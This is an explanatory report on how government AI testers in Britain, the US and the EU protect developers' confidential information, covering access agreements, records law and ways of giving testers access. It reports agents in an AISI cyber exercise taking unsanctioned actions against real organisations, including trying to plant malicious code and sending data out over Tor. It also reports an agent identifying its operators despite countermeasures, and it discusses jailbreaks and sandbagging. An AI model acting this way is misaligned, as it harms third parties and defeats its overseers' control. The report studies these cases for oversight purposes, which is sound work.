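# Protecting confidential information in government AI evaluation programmes

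## What government testers hold and who could misuse it

Government AI evaluation programmes test whether advanced AI models could help someone carry out a cyberattack, make a biological weapon or do other serious harm. Much of this work is pre-deployment evaluation, which takes place before the developer releases a model to the public. Testers need more than paying customers get. They may work with an unfinished product, a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, or the developer's own account of its safeguards. Government offices therefore hold information that a rival company, a foreign intelligence service, a criminal or a stock trader could use. In Britain and the United States, developers share most of this information voluntarily. A developer that doubts the testers' security can share less, which makes the tests worse.

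### The programmes and their access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, began testing models before release in the winter of 2023–24. It gets them under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. AISI's running list of publications, *Updates on AISI's work*, includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft among the institute's partners. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, sets out what good testing requires. Staff want both the version meant for the public and a "helpful only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful instructions. They also want to switch safeguards on and off, fine-tune the model (train it further on tasks of their own), and talk regularly with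 the developer's evaluation team, including about its internal test results.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By autumn 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Developers give it access voluntarily too. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024 and later renegotiated them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models. Developers frequently supplied models with safeguards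 reduced or removed.

That figure counts completed evaluations. NIST did not say how many led to public reports or how many took place before the models were released. It gave the total right after mentioning both testing before release and assessment after deployment, so the figure may cover both, although PYMNTS described all of the evaluations as pre-deployment. By November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its research altogether, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

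When a developer signs an agreement with one government office, staff at other offices may also see its confidential information. NIST allows evaluators from across government to take part in CAISI's tests, and in April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to share model access and exchange expert staff.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence and cyber agency, took on a central role in June 2026 under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", meaning that their cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Partners usually get access before the public, so officials could know about a model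 well over a month before its launch. The order does not create mandatory licensing, but it makes access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk, which is the chance that someone with authorised access discloses or misuses information, on purpose or by mistake.

It is still disputed how voluntary the arrangement is. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that a developer can decline to hand over a model but cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment of it. In August the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) cautioned that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully running. The White House had by then excluded open-weight models, which anyone can download. By December there was stronger evidence that the programme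 was active. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. He named no models or officials, so the claim rests on one journalist's account. If he is right, the arrangement is less voluntary in practice than the order suggests.

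In the European Union, AI providers have a legal duty to give access. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, the Office can request access through APIs (interfaces through which outside software sends requests to a model) or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Providers that refuse face fines. But this is an investigative power, which the Office uses when documents prove insufficient or its scientific panel raises an alert, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that draft procedural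 rules extended to model weights and hosting infrastructure. The Commission's final regulation restates the power over "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which may be broad enough to cover both.

The Office is still slow despite its compulsory powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In September, Euronews reported that the EU had got access to Anthropic's most powerful model after a delay of months (*The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). For now, the voluntary programmes probably hold more unreleased material than the compulsory one.

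### Four kinds of information

Much of what a developer shares is a trade secret, meaning information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. This category is too broad for planning protection because it does not specify who wants the information or when the danger ends. Three narrower kinds of information concern the developer, and a fourth belongs to the tester. Estimates of how long each kind stays sensitive rest more on judgement than on measurement.

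Model information covers a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training and runs on), its architecture, training methods, safeguard designs and unreleased capability results. A rival firm or a foreign state could use this information to save years of research, and a state that stole the weights could also run the model without safeguards. Capability results lose their value at launch, when anyone can run similar tests. Weights lose commercial value as better models appear, but a stolen model does not become less dangerous. A good training method may stay valuable for years, and nobody can take it back once a competitor understands it.

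Vulnerability information means details that could help an attacker exploit a weakness in a model's safeguards or in software that a model examined. Criminals and foreign states have obvious reasons to want it. It becomes much less useful once the weakness has a fix, but it can keep some value because some users never install the fix, and a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) may also work on other companies' models. In February 2026 AISI described an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and knowledge of such a method remains useful after any one model is fixed.

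Encryption is the extreme case. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break it. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The fix is to replace encryption across the internet, which takes years and does not protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded. The case also shows that a government can learn a dangerous secret in a private conversation, without any formal test.

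Release information is non-public knowledge of which model a developer will release, when, to whom and how capable it is. A trader could use it to buy or sell shares in a listed developer, its suppliers or its competitors, and a rival could bring forward its own launch or cut its prices. This would harm the developer and whoever trades against the informed party. The information is worthless after launch, but until then it is unusually easy to leak because a single sentence can reveal it. If governments do hold models back, news of a delay is also release information, and may move a share price more than news of the release date.

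The tester's own secrets are its test questions, scoring rules and methods. The developer under test may have the strongest motive to obtain them, because it could train a model on the questions and get a reassuring score that means little. The AI Security Institute therefore wants "non-logging guarantees", promises that the developer will not record what testers send to its model. Some of the material is dangerous in itself, because planning a realistic test can require knowing specific ways to cause harm and who might use them. A test question keeps its value for as long as the tester reuses it, but intelligence about an attacker can stay sensitive long after that.

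### A 30-day test, day by day

Suppose a fictional company, Marlow, offers its next model, Tern, to a government tester. The example's 30-day period matches the limit in the US order, and its steps mostly follow AISI's published practice.

| Day | What happens | What it leaves behind | Kind of information | Sensitive until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1 | Marlow emails to propose a slot; the tester names a team and drafts its method and the form of its report | Emails, calendar entries, staff list, draft report | Release; tester's own | Launch; retirement of the tests |
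| 1 | Marlow issues login keys for the public and helpful-only versions | Keys, set-up notes | Model | Marlow cancels the keys |
| 2 | The technical teams discuss Tern's abilities, planned safeguards and Marlow's internal results | Slides, notes, people's memories | Model | Launch for the results; years for some designs |
| 3–9 | The tester runs automated question sets | Logs on the tester's side, and on Marlow's unless it has agreed not to keep them; score tables | Tester's own; model | Retirement of the tests; launch |
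| 10 | Hacking scores come out far above those of earlier models, and the tester orders deeper tests | Minutes, messages asking specialists to clear their diaries | Model; release | Launch |
| 11–20 | Experts attack the safeguards; Tern works through a simulated company network | Working jailbreaks, full transcripts, a flaw in a real software library | Vulnerability | A fix, or longer where users do not install it |
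| 15–22 | The tester fine-tunes Tern on hacking tasks | Training data and a variant more dangerous than the original | Model; vulnerability; tester's own | Deletion of the variant; longer for the recipe |
| 21 | The tester describes a jailbreak by phone, and Marlow explains its repair | Call notes, a description of the new safeguard | Vulnerability; model | The repair; replacement of the design |
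| 25–28 | Marlow comments on the draft report; officials get a briefing | Drafts, comments, briefing note | All four | Different dates for different paragraphs |
| 29 | Marlow calls to move the launch back a week | A conversation, a changed calendar entry | Release | Launch |
| 30 | Access ends and the tester files its work | Final report, archive, backups | All four | Years for some contents |

Routine records deserve as much attention as the transcripts. An alert colleague can infer from a request for cyber specialists on day 10 that a strong model is on its way. The AI Security Institute uses one code name for each company and another for each exercise. It also divides staff into named groups with access on a need-to-know basis, meaning that each person sees only what their current task requires, whatever their clearance. Code names mainly help protect release information, and do little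 to protect a transcript in which the model's output includes its name.

The schedule is tight as well. AISI's quickest tier of testing takes one to two weeks including reporting, the next tier takes another one to two, and the most intensive can take several more. Testing a model that triggers all three tiers will not fit into 30 days. AISI has considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar "proxy" model. That would make the deadline easier to meet, but the testers would hold Marlow's secrets for longer.

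Information can also get out without a person taking it. In April 2026, AISI reported an experiment in which its staff ran an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). Despite their countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some research activities. In a programme that tests unreleased models, such a timeline could include release information.

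Three months later, agents under test did act on the outside world. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber exercise with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, including an attempt to put malicious code into a public software project. The report describes no theft of a developer's secrets. But the institute's security team first noticed the problem when it saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and the same open connection could have carried confidential material.

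AISI could establish what had happened in this incident because it still had the transcripts of all 122 runs and could search them. The obvious advice to delete everything on day 30 protects the developer, but it also destroys the records a tester needs to investigate its own mistakes.

### Protection or concealment

Marlow's draft report might contain a working jailbreak, a description of a safeguard, and an admission that one of the tests was broken. Keeping the jailbreak secret protects the public, while withholding the safeguard's design protects Marlow and hiding the broken test protects only the tester. A single "confidential" marking on the report would cover all three equally.

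The AI Security Institute (AISI) had a real example of the third item. In some of its July runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to wrongly treat the task as impossible within the permitted scope, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. AISI published both facts, which let outsiders judge the repairs without exposing any developer's trade secrets. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

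Outsiders have much less information in the United States. The executive order classifies the benchmark for cyber capabilities but not the voluntary framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official told the outlet that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then federal agencies faced a lawsuit amid allegations that the administration could be using the framework to hide corruption, according to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026). Secrecy makes these allegations hard to confirm or refute.

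Some people who accept the need for secrecy also press for openness. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican senator Ted Budd endorsed the NSA's role and the protection of American technology from theft. He also asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because other researchers and companies use the findings, including those on security flaws in Chinese models.

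The companies and the government had a clear reason to keep the encryption work secret, and they did so for months until the NSA issued a public warning with instructions for companies. The administration has also reportedly rejected or pulled back models, but VandeHei could find no clear reason why officials keep that practice hidden.

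## Agreements and laws that bind the testers

Before Marlow issues login keys for Tern, it needs the tester's written promises about everything the test will produce. General law punishes certain leaks and lets officials refuse certain requests for government records, but outside the European Union it rarely settles when a tester must delete a transcript or who may join a call, so the agreement has to. Few terms of the existing agreements are public, so most of what follows about their content is inferred from what a test produces.

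### What the agreement has to settle

The permitted-use clause comes first because the other terms depend on it. A narrow clause lets the tester examine Tern only for named risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so Marlow has a promise that its transcripts will not go to a purchasing office, a regulator or an intelligence unit looking for ways into foreign networks. A broad clause lets testers follow up an unexpected result, or return to old logs when a later model misbehaves. CAISI seems to have chosen broad terms. When NIST announced the May 2026 agreements, it listed understanding "the state of international AI competition" among their purposes, and described the agreements as flexible enough to keep up with AI progress. A reasonable compromise would list the purposes, require Marlow's consent for new ones, and explicitly exclude enforcement, purchasing and offensive use.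 Excluding offensive use matters most for software flaws, because an agency that learns of one may prefer to exploit it rather than report it.

An agreement can name the recipients as individuals, a team or a whole organisation. A list of individuals lets Marlow object to someone who left a competitor last month, but it slows the tester down on day 10, when surprising hacking scores mean it suddenly needs specialists. Naming an organisation avoids the delay but protects very little if the organisation is a government. For instance, CAISI's evaluators from other departments give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security. The best choice is probably a named team whose head can add people at once, provided that Marlow is told the same day. If someone Marlow hasn't been told about then joins a call, that is an early sign that the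 term has failed.

The agreement needs a separate clause on onward sharing because a recipient in another agency or country has not promised Marlow anything. A ban on sharing without Marlow's consent would be simplest, but it could stop a tester from warning a hospital about a flaw that Tern found in the hospital's software. The parties could instead approve a list of partners, or make an exception for urgent danger and require prompt notice to Marlow. They should set separate rules for sharing findings and giving access to Tern, since a foreign partner may need to know that Tern can break into a company network but not need to use Tern itself. Each recipient should also accept the original conditions, including the limits on further sharing.

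Sharing between governments has had some success. When Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American agreements in 2024, NIST planned to work closely with Britain's AISI to give them feedback on safety. Both companies later described specific security improvements that resulted from CAISI's evaluations. NIST says CAISI completed those evaluations in partnership with AISI.

The parties do better to set a separate deletion date for each kind of record, because a tester needs some records to investigate its own mistakes. Marlow can cancel the keys on day 30, and the tester can destroy the fine-tuned variant of Tern, which is the most dangerous thing the test creates. Transcripts could stay for a year in a sealed archive that no one can open alone. Backups need the same dates as the originals. An agency cannot promise to destroy every record, because the US Federal Records Act forbids officials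 to destroy government records outside an approved schedule, and British departments have duties under the Public Records Act 1958.

Whoever owns the results may be able to control their publication. Marlow has a fair claim to its model's outputs and anything built on its weights, and the tester has a fair claim to its questions, scores and analysis. If Marlow owned all of this material, it could block a report by refusing permission to use it. Joint ownership carries the same risk unless each owner may publish without the other's consent. A simpler arrangement is for Marlow to own the variant and the descriptions of its safeguards, and for the tester to own the tests and findings, with a licence to quote outputs. Work that federal employees write as part of their job has no copyright in the United States, so confidentiality clauses matter more there than ownership.

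### Correcting a report or vetoing it

On day 25 Marlow receives the draft report. If it has a right to correct errors, it can point out that the tester used the wrong version of Tern or misread a log. If it has a right to flag secrets, it can ask the tester to remove details such as how a safeguard recognises dangerous requests. The tester makes the final decision in both cases. If Marlow had a veto, it would make the final decision itself and could delete the sentence reporting that the safeguard failed.

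A developer's veto over publication makes the published reports very hard to interpret, because a good result may mean only that the developer allowed it to appear. Developers still have a serious argument for a veto. They hand over models voluntarily, a damaging report could drive away customers, and a company with no control over publication might stop cooperating, which would leave the government knowing less than it does now. A government that cannot get access without granting a veto might still find the tests useful in private, but it should not describe its publications as independent.

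A weak review clause can become a veto in practice. Without a deadline, Marlow can keep commenting until after the launch, and if it alone decides what counts as a secret, it can call a failure rate one. Giving Marlow five working days to comment in writing, and having a senior official outside the test team rule on disputed secrets, would prevent most of this. The official can usually keep a finding in the report while removing the details of the method. Customers benefit from knowing that testers got past a safeguard within a day, and attackers learn little from it. If a draft's conclusions soften between versions while the scores stay the same, that is a sign the review process is failing.

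A tester with no duty to publish can also leave bad results unpublished, even if the developer doesn't object. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. To protect accountability, an agreement therefore needs both a commitment to publish something by a certain date and a limit on the developer's comments.

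### Breach notice and remedies

A tester can promise to report a leak when it confirms one or as soon as it suspects one. Waiting for confirmation avoids false alarms, but the investigation may take weeks, and Marlow could cancel a stolen key in minutes. The tester should report suspected leaks of keys, weights and working jailbreaks within hours. It can take a few days to check suspected leaks of less urgent material. Marlow should have the same duty, since its logs may contain the tester's questions. A US task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The developers' reports go to the government, and a developer that wants the government to report leaks to it has to negotiate that.

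Remedies are the weakest part of any such agreement. Damages cannot undo the disclosure of a training method to a competitor, and a court order helps only before the secret gets out. Suing the US government for breach also requires a binding contract, and a memorandum of understanding often records intentions without creating enforceable duties. A company may still have a constitutional claim. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property and held that the government could owe compensation for disclosing data that a company had submitted under an explicit guarantee of confidentiality. A clear written assurance is therefore valuable even if the rest of the document is vague. Marlow's most useful remedies are probably the right to suspend access at once, the right to an independent inspection after a breach, and its freedom to withhold the next model.

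### United States

The protective clause of Executive Order 14409, in section 3(b)(ii), makes the government's access conditional on "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". The order does not set a standard for any of these requirements or say who judges what is appropriate. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so Marlow could not sue over a breach of the order itself.

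The voluntary framework under the order could fill the gap. But the White House finalised it in August without disclosing the testing metrics or reporting requirements, according to Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026), and the non-profit Protect Democracy is now suing over the framework. Meanwhile, the government may come to hold more confidential information, as the Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies could face more probing questions about architecture, training data and the results of attacks on their own safeguards. It also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract malicious actors.

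Federal statutes offer firmer protection. The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, makes it a crime for a federal officer or employee to disclose a company's trade secrets, processes or operations without legal authority. Offenders lose their jobs and can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The Act's wording is broad enough to cover most information about a model and perhaps its launch date. But the Supreme Court held in Chrysler Corp. v. Brown (1979) that companies cannot sue under the Act. They can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information, which helps against a planned disclosure but not after a leak.

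The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives anyone the right to request federal records, with exceptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, along with privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a person. For decades, many courts decided whether information was confidential by asking whether its release would probably cause the supplier substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019). It held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is necessary.

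Tern's architecture and safeguard designs would pass this test easily if Marlow obtained a written assurance. The ruling probably changed less for voluntary testing than for compulsory filings, because the federal appeals court in Washington had applied a similar rule to voluntary submissions since 1992. The public still loses access to information, because Exemption 4 does not require officials to weigh the public interest in disclosure. A 2016 amendment forbids agencies to withhold records unless they foresee harm to a protected interest or another law prohibits release, but judges have disagreed about how much harm an agency must show.

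Exemption 4 also leaves a gap for test results, because it protects information "obtained from a person" and the government itself created CAISI's scores for Tern. An agency could withhold the parts that would reveal what Marlow supplied, but a score alone may not reveal any of that information. The government could classify the score on national security grounds, but that is a separate decision with its own rules.

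Congress closed this gap for one type of contract, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), in which a federal laboratory and an outside party both contribute staff, facilities or other resources to specified research. Paragraph (A) of 15 U.S.C. 3710a(c)(7), reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 3710a*, forbids disclosure of the partner's trade secrets and confidential commercial information, with no time limit. Under paragraph (B), the laboratory's director may protect results of the joint work, including from FOIA, for up to five years after their development if they would have counted as confidential had the partner supplied them.

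Paragraph (B) is therefore optional and temporary. To apply the five-year limit, OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific and technical information, has laboratories print a legend on protected documents with the production date and agreement number. Five years is long enough to protect release information and most capability scores, but it may be too short for a fine-tuning recipe that still works on later models. It is also a long wait for the public, since a five-year-old score would not help anyone choose or regulate a current model.

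It is unknown whether CAISI's agreements with developers carry this protection. Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government* described the 2024 deals with the two companies as memorandums of understanding (MOUs). A government spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said the continuing partnerships with those companies reflected "updated MOUs". NIST's announcement of the deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did not identify their legal form. By contrast, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) used the statutory term, CRADA, for an agreement with a non-profit that develops software for testing confidential models and data.

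The different labels suggest that the developer agreements are not CRADAs, but they do not prove it. The statutory definition depends on what the parties contribute, not the document's title, and an agreement under which a developer supplies a model and CAISI supplies staff might meet it. The statute requires each agency to keep a record of all its CRADAs, so NIST could say whether these agreements are CRADAs without revealing any confidential terms. A developer can protect itself by having the agreement cite section 3710a and state which results are protected and for how long.

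The Commerce Department posted details of its three latest agreements on 5 May 2026, but later removed them. The link first returned an error message and then redirected readers to CAISI's website, which lacked the specifics, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. Rozen, Acharya and Shakil, reporting for Reuters in June, confirmed that the details had disappeared, and Reuters got no immediate explanation from the department or the White House. The Next Web cautioned that the removal did not mean the programme had ended. Still, it is hard to see what confidential information the removal protected, since the notice named companies already known to have signed and described the testing in general terms. The removal also deprived the public of an official statement that it could hold the department to.

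### United Kingdom

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which must answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Four of the Act's exemptions matter most for model testing, and only some require officials to weigh the public interest.

Section 23 covers information that came from, or relates to, the intelligence and security bodies named in the Act, including the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ. This exemption is absolute, so officials need not consider the public interest. AISI is not one of the named bodies, and its work does not become exempt just because it concerns security. It can rely on section 23 for a threat assessment that GCHQ supplied for a cyber test. For other material it may use section 24, which applies where secrecy is needed to safeguard national security. Under section 24, officials must release the information unless the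 public interest in withholding it is greater than the public interest in releasing it.

Section 41 protects information that the department obtained from someone else, if disclosure would be a breach of confidence for which that person could sue. The exemption is formally absolute, but the law of confidence has its own public-interest defence, so the public interest still has to be considered, with the burden on those who favour disclosure. Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would, or would be likely to, prejudice someone's commercial interests, and is subject to the ordinary public-interest test.

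Marlow's explanation of its safeguards would probably fall under section 41, but AISI's own score for Tern would not, because AISI did not obtain it from Marlow. To withhold the score, the department would need to show likely commercial prejudice under section 43 or a need to protect national security under section 24. A requester could then challenge its reasoning before the Information Commissioner and a tribunal. British law requires more justification than American law does after Argus Leader, at least for commercial secrets. A confidentiality clause helps Marlow, but the department must still consider each request.

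### European Union

When the EU's AI Office uses its compulsory powers, the provider cannot negotiate an agreement, so the AI Act sets the terms. Under Article 92, a request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set a deadline. The confidentiality rules in Article 78 apply to whatever the Commission obtains, including under its 2026 implementing regulation.

Article 78 binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act, including outside experts. They must protect trade secrets and source code, subject to exceptions in EU trade-secret law, such as for exposing wrongdoing. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must take "adequate and effective" cybersecurity measures, and must delete data once they no longer need it for the original purpose. They may exchange confidential information with regulators outside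 the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

These duties are much more specific than the American order's list, though "adequate" leaves much to judgement. They also legally bind the authorities, and a company can sue the EU for damage that its institutions unlawfully cause. A separate law, Regulation 1049/2001, governs requests for documents. Under it, the Commission must always refuse access that would undermine public security. It must also refuse access that would undermine commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure.

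| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Voluntary agreement | Voluntary agreement | Legal power under Article 92 |
| Main protection for a developer's secrets | Trade Secrets Act; FOIA exemption 4; stronger rules if the agreement is a CRADA | Contract and the law of confidence; sections 41 and 43 | Article 78 |
| Protection for the tester's own results | Uncertain under exemption 4; up to five years under a CRADA | Section 43 or 24, if the facts justify it | Article 78 where they contain confidential information; Regulation 1049/2001 |
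| Public-interest test when someone requests records | None under exemption 4 | Yes under sections 24 and 43; indirectly under 41; none under 23 | Yes for commercial interests; none for public security |
| Deletion | Agreement, within federal records law | Agreement, within public records law | Duty to delete once the data is no longer needed |
| Sharing with other governments | Mostly left to the agreement | Mostly left to the agreement and the law of confidence | Only under adequate confidentiality arrangements |

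On paper, the EU gives developers the clearest promises, while the United States gives them the most room to negotiate. No American or British statute determines which friendly government should see a new model first, and AISI's access was interrupted over that question in September 2026.

### The US-first request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior US official said Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared models with allies. The official also gave the companies'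 nationality as a reason and said that going first had been "our policy with every new frontier model" (Koopman, 2026, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*).

Anthropic had already withheld its Claude Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. The company said that access was at first limited to US organisations and that it was working with the government to widen it as quickly as possible. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap but said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. It is unclear from his statement whether US agencies had tested Astra first, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the claim of a consistent policy.

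The request was formally voluntary, but the companies had reason to take it seriously. Earlier in the year, the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Stan. The 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes to share model access did not prevent the request, because it was an understanding between two testing bodies and the White House went directly to the developers.

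On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the policy. According to the summary of that report in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), AISI had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the change. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, counted 17 days until access was restored, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI may have waited longer, because Anthropic had held back its model before the first report appeared. It is also unclear whether the Americans still test first but take less time.

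The American security argument has some merit. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, a government has good reason to protect its own networks before more people can use the model. Each additional tester also adds staff, computers and keys that an attacker could target. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models, according to Butcher. His claim supports caution about making more copies. It also weakens the case for singling out AISI, because a thief could steal a model directly from its developer, and a tester that works through a login does not need to hold the weights.

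Britain has its own security argument against delaying AISI's tests. British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, so a delay can leave them less time to prepare. If US agencies used all 30 days allowed under the order and the developer then released the model to its partners, AISI would start testing when other organisations already had access, and its most intensive tests can take several weeks. A second tester may also find problems the first missed, and AISI's joint work with CAISI had already helped OpenAI and Anthropic improve their security.

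Washington can argue on grounds of sovereignty that it is responsible for American companies and should not learn about a dangerous American product after a foreign government does. This argument is harder to apply to Google DeepMind, which has an American owner but is based in London. Britain has no equivalent authority. Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress that AISI cannot compel companies to share models and depends on their goodwill, which another government can influence. They want the institute to develop British testing firms and standards as well, so that its usefulness depends less on early access. Parliament could instead give AISI compulsory powers, but the EU has such powers and still waited months for Anthropic's most powerful model.

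A short, fixed head start for American agencies would meet most of the stated security concern with only a modest disadvantage to Britain, but an open-ended one would let the US government decide how much testing AISI can do. The public accounts of the September request mention no time limit, so developers and both governments have good reason to agree on one in advance. Marlow's agreement with AISI could also require Marlow to disclose promptly that it is holding a model back at another government's request, and for how long. Marlow would then need the American side's permission to do so, because news of a delay is itself release information.

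## Giving testers access while exposing less

Marlow's agreement can forbid the tester to copy Tern's weights, but that ban matters much less if the tester never holds them. A good access arrangement can prevent leaks that no court could undo, though it also limits what the tester can find out.

Marlow has four main options. The tester can send questions to Tern over the internet, work on Marlow's premises, keep a copy of the weights in a government facility, or run the test in a secure enclave. An enclave is a hardware-protected computing area whose contents stay encrypted to everyone outside it, including the machine's operator.

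### Four ways to provide access

Remote queries are the cheapest option. Tern stays on Marlow's servers, and the tester connects with a login key. The tester takes the larger risk, because its secret questions arrive on Marlow's machines in readable form. Marlow can promise not to log them, but the tester cannot easily check, and questions can end up in training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in the training of roughly half of 31 models. The rate is probably lower for questions sent privately under a no-logging promise, but nobody has measured it.

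If the testers work on Marlow's premises, they can examine Tern's internal activity without the weights leaving the building. But they may also learn more than they need, such as a launch date on a whiteboard. Marlow's staff can work out what the testers suspect by watching what they try, and a government is unlikely to let its testers type classified questions into a company's computers. This option is also hard to scale. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) notes that outside researchers have typically needed lengthy legal agreements, a secure physical site, tight limits on their questions, or some combination of these.

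A government that holds Tern's weights can ask the model anything without Marlow knowing. It can also fine-tune the model on dangerous data and use classified material. But it then has to guard Marlow's most valuable asset. The weights alone also give an incomplete picture of the product, because some safeguards are separate filters that run on Marlow's servers. Unless Marlow hands those over too, the tester learns how dangerous a stolen Tern would be but little about how well the public version resists misuse. Developers rarely agree to this option. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of a leading model's weights in order to keep a benchmark secret. Some evaluators do get direct access to weights for other high-stakes tests, but they tend to work for the developer or have close ties to it.

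| Arrangement | What the tester can learn | What can leak | Tests it prevents or hampers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote queries | Tern's answers, with safeguards on or off; effects of fine-tuning, if Marlow offers it | The tester's questions, to Marlow; keys and transcripts, to outsiders | Study of internal activity; classified questions; proof that the model stays the same from day to day |
| Marlow's premises | Answers and internal activity | The tester's questions and methods, to Marlow; plans and designs that visitors happen to see | Classified questions; exercises that need the tester's own simulated networks |
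| Government facility | Almost anything that the weights can show | The weights and the code that runs them | Tests of safeguards that exist only on Marlow's servers |
| Secure enclave | Whatever outputs both sides approve | The approved outputs; everything, if the hardware or software has a serious flaw | Improvised tests; tests with open internet access; for now, tests of the largest models |

Suppose Tern gives a poor answer to a question about growing a dangerous virus. It may lack the knowledge, its safety training may have made it withhold a better answer, or it may have detected a test and underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A tester who sends remote queries sees the same poor answer in all three cases.

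Deeper access helps the tester tell these cases apart. The tester can read the probability that Tern assigned to each possible next word, which may show that the right answer was a close second. It can train a probe, a simple classifier that looks for patterns in the model's internal activity, to detect signs that Tern recognises a test. It can also fine-tune Tern on similar questions and see whether it then answers correctly. None of these methods is conclusive, since a probe can pick up the wrong pattern and fine-tuning can teach a model something new. Together, they still make a reassuring result much harder to get by accident or deception.

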